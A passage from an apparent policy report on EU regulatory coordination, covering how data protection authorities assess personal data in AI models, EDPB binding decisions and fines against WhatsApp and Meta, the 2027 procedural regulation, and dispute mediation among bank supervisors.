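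| Model inversion | Starts with noise and adjusts it until the model recognises a chosen person | A rough likeness or profile of that person |
| Reconstruction | Pieces together an approximation of an original training record | Much of an application |

CNIL treats the last two as one family. The EDPB's list also includes exfiltration, a loose term for copying data out of a model.

The readings differ most clearly on membership inference, an attack that tests whether a record was in a model's training data. A model's predictions are often more confident for records it was trained on than for new ones. To learn what that difference looks like, an attacker can train substitute models on some records but not others, then train a classifier to tell the two kinds of output apart. Because the attack retrieves no text, Hamburg's authority thought it revealed only that certain data had probably been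 used in training, and nothing about what the model stores. For the EDPB, an inference about a person can be enough for a model to contain personal data. If a model was trained on job applications, for example, the attack could reveal to an employer that an employee had been looking for another job.

The word "insignificant" is harder to turn into a test result, partly because the likelihood of extraction grows with the number of attempts. If one query produces an applicant's phone number with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of seeing it at least once in *n* attempts is

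P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of extracting a person's data, the chance of at least one success is about 2% after 20 attempts and 63% after 1,000. The same model could therefore look safe inside a company that limits its staff to a few queries and unsafe on a public website. The EDPB accepts that supervisors may require different levels of testing in the two settings, but it gives neither a number of attempts nor a maximum probability. If the likelihood must be insignificant for every person, an average is not enough, and the developer has to look for the applicant whose data is easiest to extract, possibly the one with the most unusual career.

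### French guidance and the PANAME library

CNIL has gone furthest in turning the Opinion into instructions. It published its guidance on the status of models on 22 July 2025, as Bouguettaya reports in *France*. In the English version, *Analysing the status of an AI model with regard to the GDPR* (2026), CNIL tells providers to analyse every model they train on a database containing personal data and to keep the analysis ready for inspection.

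The provider starts by looking for warning signs, such as names or exact birth dates in the training data, duplicates, people with rare characteristics, many parameters relative to the amount of data, and further training on personal data. The CV model would show several. A non-generative model might too. CNIL gives the example of one that predicts lung cancer from pollution and patients' medical histories. If only a few patients come from a certain area, an attacker might use the model's scores to work out whether one of them has the disease. The absence of warning signs doesn't prove that a model is safe, and CNIL expects attack tests in most cases.

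It recommends trying easy attacks before harder ones. Suppose a hospital trains a language model on public text and then on pseudonymised medical reports, in which codes replace the patients' names. Simple prompts extract personal data from the public text but nothing from the reports. The hospital may stop there if it assumes that the medical data is just as easy to extract and protects the model accordingly. Otherwise, it can try harder attacks to find out how exposed the reports are. A developer willing to accept the GDPR's duties can therefore do less testing.

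CNIL also allows an approach close to Hamburg's. A company can place a model that contains personal data inside a system with access limits, output filters and safeguards against copying the model. If the likelihood of extracting personal data through the system is then insignificant, use of the system may fall outside the GDPR, even though the model remains subject to it. However, CNIL always requires the provider to carry out attack tests on such a system.

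If someone later extracts personal data from a supposedly anonymous model, the provider must consider whether it has had a data breach, which it may need to report within 72 hours. CNIL can order the provider to retrain or withdraw the model. But the provider may escape liability if its analysis was sufficient and well documented, an unforeseeable technical advance made the attack possible, and it responded properly.

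Smaller companies may struggle to run these tests. CNIL's *PANAME* (2025) announced a project to build a common software library, explaining that research on such attacks is scattered, that the available code needs a lot of work before companies can use it, and that there is no standard way to write the tests. CNIL's partners are the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI; PEReN, a state centre of expertise on digital platforms, which does most of the programming; and a research project led by the institute Inria. The library is meant to make some of the tests cheaper and more uniform, and at least part of it will be open source.

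The project was due to last 18 months from June 2025. In February 2026, CNIL invited companies and public bodies across the EU to volunteer as testers. It planned a launch workshop for 13 April, trials until June, and publication of the library in autumn 2026. Shared code would help with disagreements about evidence, since two authorities could at least run the same attack, but they would still have to decide what result is good enough.

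An attack test on a model that may contain personal data can itself be processing of personal data, so CNIL tells participants to identify a legal basis, work in a secure environment and make no decisions about individuals based on the results. It regards the trials as scientific research. Hamburg had cited the possible illegality of attacks as a reason not to count them, while France is helping to build the tools for them. These positions are partly compatible, because Hamburg was thinking of outsiders who break through safeguards, not developers who test their own models.

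When CNIL published the English version, guidance on what providers must do if a model contains personal data was still to come. CNIL's programme also includes open-source models, which anyone can download and change. CNIL has built a tool that traces which of these models descend from which, and its *AI* (2026) announced an updated version on 26 August 2026. The tool could help a company discover that its model descends from one that an authority has found unlawful.

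### Germany's consultation

Germany's federal authority, the BfDI, began by consulting the public rather than issuing instructions. Its consultation on personal data in AI models ran from 10 July to 31 August 2025. In opening it, the BfDI (2025) warned that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data. *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, by two of the authority's staff (Bortnikov and Gosten, 2026), presented the results the following January.

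Bortnikov and Gosten evaluated 30 responses, more than half of them from business. A sixth of the views on anonymity held that language models are always anonymous, another sixth that they never are, and two thirds favoured a case-by-case assessment based on risk. Public bodies also disagreed. One wrote that a language model is a mathematical abstraction and always anonymous. Another said that the conditions for anonymity are hardly realistic in practice, so it does not treat language models as anonymous. Bortnikov and Gosten noted that the view that language models are always anonymous contradicts the EDPB's Opinion, which was then more than half a year old.

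The lobby groups disagreed about what follows from uncertainty. Bitkom's *Datenschutzkonformer Umgang mit personenbezogenen Daten in KI-Modellen* (2025) stressed that models are not databases and that training serves to learn patterns. The civil society group D64 (2025) argued that providers cannot prove that people are unidentifiable, so the law must treat their models as processing personal data. This is a dispute about the burden of proof. The EDPB is closer to D64 on this point, although it does not accept that proof is impossible.

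Respondents agreed even less about the risk of extraction. Bortnikov and Gosten found that respondents described this risk as real or high in 37% of their views, as low in 27%, and as reduced by technical and organisational measures in 16%. Respondents named suitable tests, including membership inference and estimates of how likely a model is to reproduce a text within a set number of prompts. Yet in 28% of the comments on such methods, respondents said that the methods reveal little about anonymity, and in the same share they said that no tool finds every risk. On people's rights, 76% preferred measures at system level, such as filters, because retraining costs too much and nobody can yet reliably delete one person's data from a finished model.

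These percentages come from only 30 self-selected respondents, so they are a poor measure of opinion in Germany. They are better evidence that the Opinion had not produced a shared understanding among the people who have to apply it. The BfDI was collecting practical experience and did not announce a new test with the results.

### How far the Opinion settled the dispute

The procedure worked on the narrow question that Ireland asked. No authority can easily maintain that language models never contain personal data, and Hamburg's authority, the HmbBfDI, has accepted this. Its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025*, describes the authority's 2024 theses as a contribution to the debate that the Opinion has now replaced.

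The HmbBfDI's inspections have changed less. They still concentrate on safeguards in the system around the model. The authority reasons that these safeguards need to be much the same whether or not the developer claims the model is anonymous, because the danger of extraction arises when people use the system. It also considers it practically impossible to show that a large language model's training data was lawful, since so much of it comes from the open internet.

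In October 2025 the Hamburg authority finished assessing LLMoin, a text assistant for public officials, against the Opinion. It asked whether filters and the model's standing instructions adequately limited the extraction of personal data, and found them sufficient for an internal tool with a limited number of users. A list of blocked names lets people object to what the system says about them. This approach is compatible with the Opinion, because an authority that assumes a model may contain personal data can weigh the safeguards without demanding proof of anonymity. Still, Hamburg went on asking for similar evidence after changing its legal reading.

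Another Hamburg case is harder to reconcile with the Opinion. The city's police wanted to train video surveillance software on footage from two squares. The developer, a Fraunhofer research institute, said that the models store only abstract parameters and that recovering the footage was practically impossible, partly because Hamburg's data made up a very small share of the total. The authority raised no fundamental objection. Its account of the case relies on the institute's explanation and describes no attack tests, although a model could still have memorised an unusual scene from a small share of the data.

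Denmark's position is less clear, because the authority's published view differs from the state's own legal advice. In October 2025 Kammeradvokaten, the government's lawyers, still cited the Sønderborg case as the authority's practice on the question, and no later ruling had replaced it, but they did not rely on it. They concluded that courts would most likely find personal data in the models behind Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant that Danish ministries wanted to use. They thought the planned uses were lawful, but not beyond doubt, because no court or authority had yet shown how thoroughly a user must check a model's training. They advised public bodies to prepare a way to stop using the product within a reasonable period.

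The Opinion's wording makes further divergence likely. Lölfing, in *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, counted 16 uses of "case by case" and 161 of "may" or "might", and suspected the ambiguity could be deliberate. Authorities with such different starting points probably could not have agreed on more precise wording within 14 weeks. The ambiguity also weakens the threat of a binding decision. An authority that declared all models anonymous would be easy to challenge, but one that looked at the documents and accepted only two kinds of attack test could say it had taken utmost account of the Opinion.

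Counting from Denmark's guidance in October 2023, the EDPB took 14 months to respond, and France took another seven to publish detailed instructions. By then companies had replaced many of the models that started the debate.

The taskforce that the EDPB set up for authorities investigating ChatGPT might have produced more concrete answers. A company's cross-border cases are normally run by a lead authority in the country of its main EU establishment, but OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had no EU establishment until February 2024. The taskforce's report of May 2024 covered the separate stages of processing, fairness and the use of text from the web. The taskforce held, for example, that people have not necessarily made their sensitive data public just because others can find it online. The EDPB drew on the report for the Opinion, and in April 2025 Jambert and De Cicco listed a taskforce on generative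 AI enforcement among its current work. Decisions in investigations would show how much testing is enough, but in October 2025 Kammeradvokaten was still waiting for them, including any from Ireland as OpenAI's lead authority.

In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled in *EDPS v SRB* that pseudonymised data is not necessarily personal data for everyone who receives it, because a recipient may have no reasonable means of identifying the people concerned. Two months later the European Commission proposed adding a similar test to the GDPR's definition of personal data. A company that rents a model and has never seen the training data could try to argue that it cannot reasonably identify anyone. That argument would be weak if the model produces a full name and address, since these identify the person without any further information.

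### National lists for impact assessments

An earlier set of opinions dealt with impact assessments. The GDPR requires an organisation to write one, setting out the risks and the planned safeguards, before it processes personal data in a way likely to put people at high risk. "High risk" is as open to interpretation as "insignificant", so each authority must publish a list of the kinds of processing that need an assessment. If the list covers activities that affect several member states, the authority must first send the draft to the EDPB for a compulsory opinion.

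Many data protection authorities submitted draft lists of processing that requires an impact assessment in 2018, soon after the GDPR took effect. The EDPB compared the drafts with common criteria and asked for additions and deletions. For instance, it considered that processing biometric data does not by itself require an assessment, but does when the purpose is to identify people and another risk factor is present. Otherwise, a company that uses fingerprints at its office door could have needed an assessment in one country but not in another.

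This was an easier task than the one Ireland set. The EDPB had drafts to review and could ask an authority to change a particular entry, and anyone could later check whether the authority had done so. The EDPB aimed for consistency but did not require identical lists, so a company active in several countries still had to consult several of them.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed replacing the national lists of processing that needs an assessment with a single EU list, and adding a list of processing that needs none. The EDPB would draft both lists and the Commission would adopt them. This would remove differences between the national lists, but authorities could still disagree about whether a particular CV sorter fits an entry.

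## Binding decisions by a board of data protection authorities

Under Article 65 of the GDPR, the EDPB can settle a dispute between national authorities about a particular company with a decision that, unlike its opinions, is binding. The AI Act does not give its AI Board this power. The EDPB adopted nine such decisions between 2020 and 2023, and in seven of those cases the company received a larger fine than the lead authority had proposed.

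### From complaint to final decision

Suppose the company that sells the CV sorter has its head office in Portugal, and a rejected applicant in Austria complains that the model still contains her application. The Austrian authority passes the complaint to the Portuguese one, which leads the case because the company's main establishment is there. The Austrian authority remains an "authority concerned". According to *Explaining one-stop-shop* (Rijo, 2026), an authority has that status if the company has an establishment in its country, if the processing substantially affects people there, or if the authority received a complaint.

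Under Article 60, the lead authority investigates, acts as the company's only contact and sends a draft decision to the other authorities concerned. It must send the draft without delay, but the GDPR sets no deadline. The other authorities then have four weeks to raise a "relevant and reasoned objection". The objection must dispute either whether the company broke the GDPR or whether the planned measures comply with it, and must show what risk the draft poses to people's rights.

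A comment doesn't count as an objection, according to the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2021 on the application of Article 65(1)(a) GDPR* (2021). If Austria writes that it would have liked more attack tests, Portugal has to consider the remark but can go ahead with its draft. Austria has probably raised an objection if it writes that the draft wrongly clears the company, because without those tests nobody can rule out that the model reveals applicants' salaries.

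If nobody objects, the draft binds all the authorities concerned. If Portugal's authority accepts an objection, it circulates a revised draft, and the others have two weeks to respond. If it rejects the objection, or considers it irrelevant or badly reasoned, it must refer the dispute to the EDPB.

The EDPB has one month to decide from the day its chair and the lead authority agree that the file is complete. The chair can add a second month if the case is complex. A decision needs two thirds of all members entitled to vote, whether or not they attend, or 18 votes when only the 27 member states vote. If the EDPB can't reach that number within the two months, it has two more weeks to adopt a decision by simple majority, or 14 votes, and it may change the text to get them. The chair's vote breaks a tie. The lead authority then has one month from notification to issue a final decision to the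 company, which must give full effect to the EDPB's decision.

The EDPB rules on the objections without investigating anything itself. Except in unusual circumstances, it considers only documents that the authorities supplied before the dispute reached its members. If Portugal never ran a membership inference attack on the CV model, the EDPB could not find that the model fails one. It could at most tell Portugal to investigate further. The procedure is therefore better suited to disagreements about what the law requires than about what a product does.

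### The urgency route

Article 66 provides a faster procedure when an authority sees an urgent need to protect people. Any authority concerned can impose provisional measures in its own country for up to three months. It can also ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision, which the EDPB must adopt within two weeks by simple majority. An authority can make the same request if the competent authority has failed to act.

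In May 2021, Hamburg's data protection authority banned Facebook from using WhatsApp users' data for its own purposes, then asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) for final measures covering the whole EU. The EDPB refused in July because it lacked the evidence to conclude that Facebook was using the data this way, and it asked the Irish authority to look into it.

Norway's authority had more success against Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. In July 2023 it announced a temporary ban on behavioural advertising, which selects adverts by tracking what people do, unless Meta obtained consent. The penalty for breaking the ban was one million kroner a day. In October the EDPB ordered Ireland to impose a ban throughout the European Economic Area within two weeks. Norway has no vote on the EDPB, but it had a stronger case than Hamburg because the EDPB had already rejected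 Meta's main legal argument in December 2022. The urgency route seems to work better when the authorities have settled how to read the law and a company is not complying than when the facts are still in doubt.

### How WhatsApp's fine grew

According to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *GDPR* (2026), the Irish authority opened an investigation on its own initiative in December 2018 into whether WhatsApp told people clearly enough what it did with their data. Two years later it circulated a draft decision with a proposed fine of €30 million to €50 million. Eight authorities objected, and months of talks produced no consensus. Ireland referred the dispute in June 2021 to the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which adopted its decision on 28 July.

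One dispute concerned people who had never used WhatsApp. When a user let the app read the phone's address book, WhatsApp converted non-users' numbers into shortened codes, each of which could stand for several phone numbers. Ireland's draft decision accepted that these codes were not personal data. The EDPB held that they were, partly because WhatsApp stored them with the phone number of the user whose address book they came from, which made it easier to work out whom a code stood for. The later question about AI models was similar, since in both cases a company had encoded people's data and argued that nobody was identifiable any more. But in the WhatsApp case, the EDPB could give a definite answer because the case file described how the system worked.

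The EDPB also found that WhatsApp had not properly explained the "legitimate interests" it relied on, and that its failings together breached the GDPR's general principle of transparency. The board cut the time WhatsApp had to comply from six months to three.

The EDPB also told Ireland to calculate the fine differently, but did not name a figure. Ireland had to consider the turnover of the whole Facebook group when choosing the amount, as well as when checking the legal maximum. It also had to count every breach, whereas its draft had in effect counted only the most serious.

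Ireland's final decision of 20 August 2021 set the total fine at €225 million, 4.5 times the top of its original range. It imposed €90 million for breaking the transparency principle, €75 million for failing to inform non-users, and €30 million for each of two breaches concerning the information given to users. The draft had not found a breach of the transparency principle. Without that fine, the total would still have been €135 million, or 2.7 times the top of the range, so the new findings about non-users and the new method of calculation must also have raised the total considerably.

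The case took about 32 months. The Irish authority took 24 months to produce its draft decision, the authorities then argued over it for more than five, and the EDPB took less than two to reach its own decision. The Irish authority adopted the final decision 23 days later.

### The nine decisions

The EDPB's list of these rulings, *Binding decision of the Board (Art. 65)*, had nine entries in June 2026. France led the Accor case and Ireland led the other eight. The last column of the table below shows the time from the lead authority's circulation of its first draft to its final decision.

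| Company and subject | EDPB decision | Draft outcome | Final outcome | Draft to final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter: late report of a data breach | 9 November 2020 | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 | 7 months |
| WhatsApp: information for users and non-users | 28 July 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million | 8 months |
| Accor: marketing emails from a hotel group | 15 June 2022 | €100,000 | €600,000 | Over a year |
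| Instagram: children's contact details | 28 July 2022 | Legal basis accepted | Legal basis rejected; €405 million | 9 months |
| Facebook: behavioural advertising | 5 December 2022 | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million | 15 months |
| Instagram: behavioural advertising | 5 December 2022 | €18 million to €23 million | €180 million | 9 months |
| WhatsApp: use of data to improve the service | 5 December 2022 | No new fine | €5.5 million | 9 months |
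| Facebook: transfers of data to the United States | 13 April 2023 | Suspension of transfers, no fine | Suspension and €1.2 billion | 10 months |
| TikTok: children's accounts | 2 August 2023 | No breach of the fairness principle | Breach added; €345 million | 12 months |

The table shows no increase in the fine in two cases, Instagram's and TikTok's, both about children, but in each the EDPB added a breach that was missing from the draft. It never made an outcome milder overall. Most of the disputes were about remedies. The EDPB files seven of the nine under "fines", and Accor's, which has no subject labels, was also about a fine.

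The table can't establish that Ireland is lenient, because it includes only disputed drafts, and authorities have little reason to dispute a draft for being too harsh. The definition of an objection also makes such objections less likely, since an excessive fine rarely endangers anybody's data. In the one French case, Poland's authority objected to the draft and Accor's fine rose sixfold, which also counts against an explanation based on Ireland alone.

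The procedure is very rare. The EDPB counted 414 new cross-border cases in its register in 2025 and 1,299 procedures under Article 60, of which 572 led to final decisions. It adopted no decision under Article 65 that year. The nine binding decisions since 2018 equal 1.6% of the final decisions from 2025 alone, so they must be an even smaller share of all final decisions since the GDPR took effect.

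Many cross-border cases are small, such as a customer who can't get an account deleted, and give authorities little to disagree about. But an objection may also delay a case for most of a year, which gives authorities a reason not to object to a draft decision they doubt.

There is some evidence that the early decisions made later ones unnecessary. In December 2022 the EDPB rejected the argument that Meta needed to show behavioural adverts to perform its contract with users, which the Irish authority, as lead authority, had accepted in its draft. When the Irish authority later examined LinkedIn's targeted advertising, it rejected the same argument without being told to. It circulated that draft in July 2024 and no authority objected, so no binding decision was needed, and it fined LinkedIn €310 million in October.

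A binding decision about one legal argument leaves a company free to try another. After Meta lost on the contract argument, it switched its legal basis to legitimate interests in April 2023 and continued much as before. Norway then used the urgency route to stop this practice. A provider told that its bias test is inadequate could likewise return with a slightly different test.

### Who can take the EDPB to court

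Lead authorities have challenged some of these decisions in court. An authority has two months from notification to ask the EU courts to annul a decision, according to the EDPB's *Article 65 FAQ*.

Ireland challenged part of the three decisions of December 2022. Wiggin's *European Data Protection Board (EDPB) adopts Article 65 dispute resolution binding decisions* says the Facebook and Instagram drafts concerned the lawfulness and transparency of behavioural advertising. Other authorities had objected that Ireland never examined whether Meta also used sensitive data, such as data about people's health or politics. The EDPB agreed that this was a gap and ordered Ireland to investigate further and write new drafts. Ireland accepted the rest of the decisions but argued that the EDPB can judge a draft but cannot order an investigation.

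The General Court, the lower of the two EU courts, ruled against Ireland on 29 January 2025 in *Data Protection Commission v EDPB*. It held that the EDPB can order a lead authority to investigate further. An objection may concern whether a company broke the GDPR, and the authorities sometimes can't settle that because the lead authority didn't investigate it. If the EDPB had to accept the limits of the investigation, a lead authority could keep any awkward question from its colleagues by not investigating it. The Court also rejected the argument that such an order violates a national authority's independence. The ruling closes a serious loophole, but it came more than two years after the EDPB's order, and the lead authority still carries out the extra investigation itself.

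Companies had a harder time getting their cases heard. In December 2022 the General Court refused to hear WhatsApp's request to annul the EDPB's 2021 decision, because it considered that decision only a step towards the Irish one, which WhatsApp could challenge before an Irish court. According to the law firm DAC Beachcroft, the EDPB defended this position by arguing that Ireland had kept some discretion in carrying out the board's findings. Germany intervened on the EDPB's side, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's official notice of the judgment, *WhatsApp Ireland v European Data Protection Board* (2026).

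The Court of Justice overturned that order on 10 February 2026, in case C-97/23 P. It held that the EDPB's decision was final on every issue referred to the board and bound all the authorities concerned. The decision also affected WhatsApp directly, because Ireland could not depart from findings such as the existence of a breach. Ireland could choose the exact fine, but the Court evidently did not think this made the findings less binding.

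WhatsApp welcomed the ruling and called the EDPB an "unelected authority", according to *WhatsApp wins right to challenge €225m Irish privacy fine* (The Irish Times, 2026). The complaint has some merit, because before 2026 a company could face a much larger fine because of a body it could not sue directly. It could ask an Irish court to refer the validity of the EDPB's decision to the Court of Justice, but the Irish court had to agree to do so.

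The new right makes the EDPB easier to hold to account and its decisions less final. A company may now have to challenge the EDPB's findings in Luxembourg and, separately, the national authority's own choices, such as the exact amount of the fine, in the national courts. The Court of Justice sent the question of whether WhatsApp had broken the GDPR back to the General Court, which does not appear to have ruled on it by the autumn of 2026, five years after the fine. WhatsApp had already rewritten its European privacy notice in late 2021 in response to the decision.

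### Delay and the choice of a home country

Law firms that advise companies on these cases mostly criticise the delays. Matheson's *New era for cross-border GDPR enforcement* refers to "systematic failings", and McCann FitzGerald's *New Regulation to Streamline Cross-Border GDPR Enforcement* blames national differences in procedure. The GDPR left matters such as hearings and access to the file to national law, so an authority's own courts might require it to repeat a step.

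Most of the delay occurs inside the lead authority, before other authorities see a draft they can object to. Disputes between authorities explain only a small part of it. In September 2018 Meta notified Ireland of data breaches involving users' login tokens. Ireland issued its final decisions in December 2024, with fines totalling €251 million, according to *Ireland's Data Protection Commission publishes 2024 annual report* (2025). That took more than six years, although no other authority objected to the drafts. WhatsApp's disputed case took less than half as long.

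Ireland's data protection authority has a heavy workload. It concluded 145 cross-border complaints as lead authority in 2024, along with more than 10,000 other cases from individuals. Large investigations also produce large fines that companies contest at every stage, and an authority that hurries may lose in court. These are fair points in Ireland's defence, but they are also reasons not to let one national authority handle so many of the largest companies.

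Companies have some control over which authority is their lead authority. A company's main establishment is its place of central administration, unless another EU office decides how the company uses data and has the power to carry out those decisions. A company can therefore change its lead authority by moving those decisions to another office. A company with no EU establishment has no lead authority, and every authority in the European Economic Area can pursue it separately, which is a strong reason to open an office there. Rijo puts Ireland's share of GDPR fines at 66%, presumably by value.

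That figure fits opposite explanations. Ireland may attract companies because they expect mild treatment, or it may impose the most fines because it hosts the companies with the most users and the highest turnover. Low corporate tax and the English language attracted many of these companies years before the GDPR applied. Lenient supervision could still be a reason to stay, or to choose Ireland over the Netherlands today.

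Distinguishing between these explanations would require something like the rotation of American bank examiners, but two data protection authorities rarely assess the same company under the same provision. The closest substitute is comparing draft decisions with final ones, which covers only the nine cases in which somebody complained about the draft.

Doing without a lead authority also has drawbacks. Before 2018, each authority applied its own national law, and a company active across Europe could face parallel proceedings over the same conduct. Returning to that system would remove the reason to choose a lenient home country, but the maker of a CV sorter might receive up to 30 sets of questions about one model. The present system at least gives the Austrian authority a way to contest Portugal's reading. The Court of Justice also held in 2021, in a case about Facebook in Belgium, that an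 authority other than the lead can bring its own proceedings in specific circumstances, such as urgent cases.

### New procedural rules from April 2027

The EU has responded with a regulation on procedure, Regulation (EU) 2025/2518. It was published in the Official Journal on 12 December 2025 (European Parliament, *Further specifying procedural rules relating to the enforcement*) and came into force on 1 January 2026. It applies from 2 April 2027, according to the EDPB's annual report for 2025 (EDPB, 2026). The rules on investigations cover only complaints lodged and inquiries opened after that date, while the rules on disputes also cover older investigations if the referral to the EDPB comes after it.

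The European Parliament and Council's *Additional procedural rules on the enforcement of Regulation (EU) 2016/679* (2025) mainly adds deadlines where the GDPR had none.

| Step | GDPR alone | From 2 April 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a complaint to the lead authority | No fixed limit | 6 weeks |
| Lead authority confirms that it is competent | No fixed limit | 6 weeks |
| Summary of key issues for the other authorities | Not required | 3 months after confirmation |
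| Draft decision | "Without delay" | 15 months after confirmation, plus up to 12 in exceptional cases |
| Objections | 4 weeks | 4 weeks |
| Revising the draft or referring the dispute | No fixed limit | 3 months |
| EDPB checks whether the objections are admissible | No fixed limit | 4 weeks |
| Company comments on new points | No fixed limit | Up to 2 weeks |
| EDPB decision | 1 month, plus 1 month, plus 2 weeks | Unchanged |
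| Final national decision | 1 month | Unchanged |

With every extension, a disputed complaint would take a little over three years, even if the lead authority never revised its draft. WhatsApp's case took less time under the old rules. The regulation therefore does more to prevent six-year investigations than to speed up ordinary disputes. The 15-month period begins when competence is confirmed, a step the regulation describes only for complaints, so it is less clear when the period begins for an inquiry that an authority opens itself.

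A decision made after a deadline is still valid, but missing the deadline can have consequences. If a complainant sues the authority for inaction, the court must take the missed deadline into account. When a lead authority extends the time for its draft, another authority can warn that people's rights need protection. If the extended period then ends without a draft, the authority that gave the warning can impose provisional measures in its own country without having to prove urgency.

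Cases that resemble earlier ones can follow a simpler track, with a 12-month limit for the draft. A dispute about personal data in an AI model would probably not qualify. The recitals exclude, in principle, cases that raise a general legal issue or involve the overlap between data protection and other fields of law, and any authority concerned can veto the track within two weeks.

More importantly, the lead authority must now send the other authorities an early summary of the facts, the legal issues and the provisions it thinks the company may have broken. They have four weeks to comment. If the authorities still disagree about the scope of an investigation that began with a complaint, the lead authority must ask the EDPB for an urgent binding decision.

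Under these rules, the authorities could have argued about whether to investigate Meta's use of sensitive data near the start of the advertising cases, which began with complaints. Instead, the EDPB ordered that investigation more than four years after the complaints, and Ireland then challenged the order in court. In the CV case, Austria could insist at the outset that the investigation cover whether the model contains personal data. That would not guarantee a particular attack test, because the EDPB would decide the scope and Portugal would still choose how to investigate.

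In exchange, once the authorities have agreed on the scope, or if none of them comments on the summary, they can normally no longer object that the investigation was too narrow. They can still object if the lead authority left out something agreed, or if new information shows that the draft poses a significant risk to people's rights. An understaffed authority that misses the four-week deadline could therefore lose the chance to make an objection that the General Court's 2025 ruling would have allowed at the end.

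The mandatory referral also does not apply to inquiries that a lead authority opens on its own initiative, like the one into WhatsApp in 2018. The other authorities can comment on the scope of such an inquiry and ask for joint operations, but they cannot make the lead authority refer the disagreement to the EDPB at that stage.

The regulation also requires the EDPB to publish yearly figures on cross-border cases, including how many complaints the authorities rejected and how long the average case took. Outsiders will be able to use these figures to check whether the deadlines work, but the EDPB doesn't have to publish the number of objections.

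## Joint decisions and mediation among bank supervisors

Bank supervisors in the European Union try to write a joint decision every year for each large cross-border bank, whereas under the GDPR one authority drafts a decision and the others can object to it. The bank supervisors do this in a college of supervisors, a standing group of the authorities that supervise parts of the same bank. If they can't agree, they can ask the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that promotes consistent bank supervision, to mediate and in some cases to impose a settlement, but they almost never do.

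### One bank with three supervisors

A bank might have its parent company in Sweden and subsidiaries in Hungary and Poland. Each subsidiary is a separate company with its own licence and capital, and its country's authority supervises it. The Swedish authority supervises the parent and the group as a whole, so it is the consolidating supervisor, or home supervisor, and runs the college. The Hungarian and Polish authorities are the host supervisors.

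This college is small. Colleges range from two authorities to 20 or more from all over the world, according to the EBA's *Supervisory colleges*. None of the three countries in the example uses the euro. The euro area has a single supervisory system led by the European Central Bank, so a bank that operates only there counts as domestic and needs no college. The EBA's *Supervisory Convergence* (2026) lists 45 colleges for European banking groups and two for groups from elsewhere.

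Each year the three authorities assess the risks in their parts of the bank, and the Swedish authority combines these assessments into one for the whole group. They then have to agree on how much capital the group and each subsidiary must hold. The legal minimum is 8% of risk-weighted assets, a total in which a risky loan counts for more than a safe one. Supervisors add a requirement for risks that the minimum doesn't fully cover, such as dependence on a few large borrowers.

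Suppose the Swedish authority proposes an add-on of 1.5% for the Polish subsidiary, while the Polish authority wants 3% because half of the subsidiary's loans are to property developers in Warsaw. Both are applying the same rule, that a bank's capital must cover its risks, but they disagree about how much capital that requires. If the subsidiary has €10 billion of risk-weighted assets, the difference is €150 million of capital.

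Article 113 of the EU's Capital Requirements Directive gives the supervisors four months to reach a joint decision from the day the Swedish authority sends round the group risk report. If they fail, each authority decides for the part it supervises, after considering the others' views. The Swedish authority sets the requirement for the group, and the Polish authority can impose its 3% in Poland. A host supervisor can therefore apply its own view in its own country without persuading the others, unlike the Austrian data protection authority in the CV case, which could only object to a Portuguese draft.

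Any of the three can refer the dispute to the EBA, but only before the four months end. The authorities must then defer their own decisions, and the EBA has one month to decide, so under these rules a dispute about capital lasts five months at most.

### Binding and non-binding mediation

The EBA offers non-binding and binding mediation. In non-binding mediation, it helps the authorities talk and may suggest a solution, which they can refuse. Binding mediation is available only where an EU law provides for it, as the Capital Requirements Directive does, and the EBA can end it with an order.

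The EBA's *Decision on Settlement of Disagreements Rules of Procedure* (2020) sets out how binding mediation works. An authority files a request, or the EBA's chairperson opens a case without one. The chairperson sets a time limit and acts as mediator. If the talks fail, the case goes to a panel whose members have no stake in the dispute and no direct links to the authorities involved. The panel takes written arguments, may hear both sides, and proposes a decision. The EBA's Board of Supervisors, on which the heads of the national authorities vote, then adopts the final decision. That decision must require at least one party to take or stop an action by a certain date.

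If an authority ignores the EBA's decision, the EBA can order the bank itself to comply where EU rules apply directly to the bank. The EDPB has no comparable power over a company when a lead authority won't act on an EDPB decision.

The proceedings are secret until the dispute is settled. If the chairperson's mediation succeeds, the Board of Supervisors receives a report that doesn't name the authorities unless they agree. Outsiders may learn only that a dispute occurred and roughly what type it was.

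### What the colleges have agreed on

Colleges have handled joint decisions on capital much better than those on recovery plans, in which a bank sets out how it would rescue itself in a crisis. In its assessment for 2016, the EBA found the joint decisions on capital and liquidity well reasoned. The same colleges struggled to agree on recovery plans, and their decisions were late, covered only part of the banking group or were never made.

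A year later, members still could not reach a full joint decision on the group's recovery plan in around half of the 20 colleges the EBA monitored closely (EBA, 2018). The main reason was that some authorities wanted separate plans for individual companies in addition to the group's plan. In the example, the Polish authority might doubt that a plan written in Stockholm would help the Polish subsidiary much if the whole group were in trouble. The EBA pointed out that the authorities had not used every tool they had, particularly mediation.

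By 2025 the EBA was following six colleges closely, and its staff attended nine of their meetings. It rated cooperation as good overall and the main documents as complete and clear, but it criticized how the supervisors talked to each other. In some colleges the home supervisor supplied most of the information and did most of the questioning. Documents sometimes arrived shortly before the meeting. Supervisors tended to discuss one company at a time, so risks to the group as a whole got less attention.

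Some colleges also settled parts of the joint decision in writing and discussed the proposed capital figures only a little in the meetings on the group's risks. That may be efficient when everybody agrees, but it makes a signed joint decision weak evidence that the host supervisors examined the home supervisor's reasoning.

### The published disputes

The EBA's *Mediation* web page lists binding decisions from only two disputes, one in 2018 and one in 2023. Neither was about a college's decision on capital.

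In a 2018 case, Romania's central bank and the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that plans for the failure of large banks in the euro area, disagreed about these plans for two banking groups. Romania's central bank asked the EBA for help. According to the EBA (2018), its decisions gave the two authorities a framework for continuing their planning and deciding on the next steps. This sounds more like a ruling on how to proceed than on what the plans should contain.

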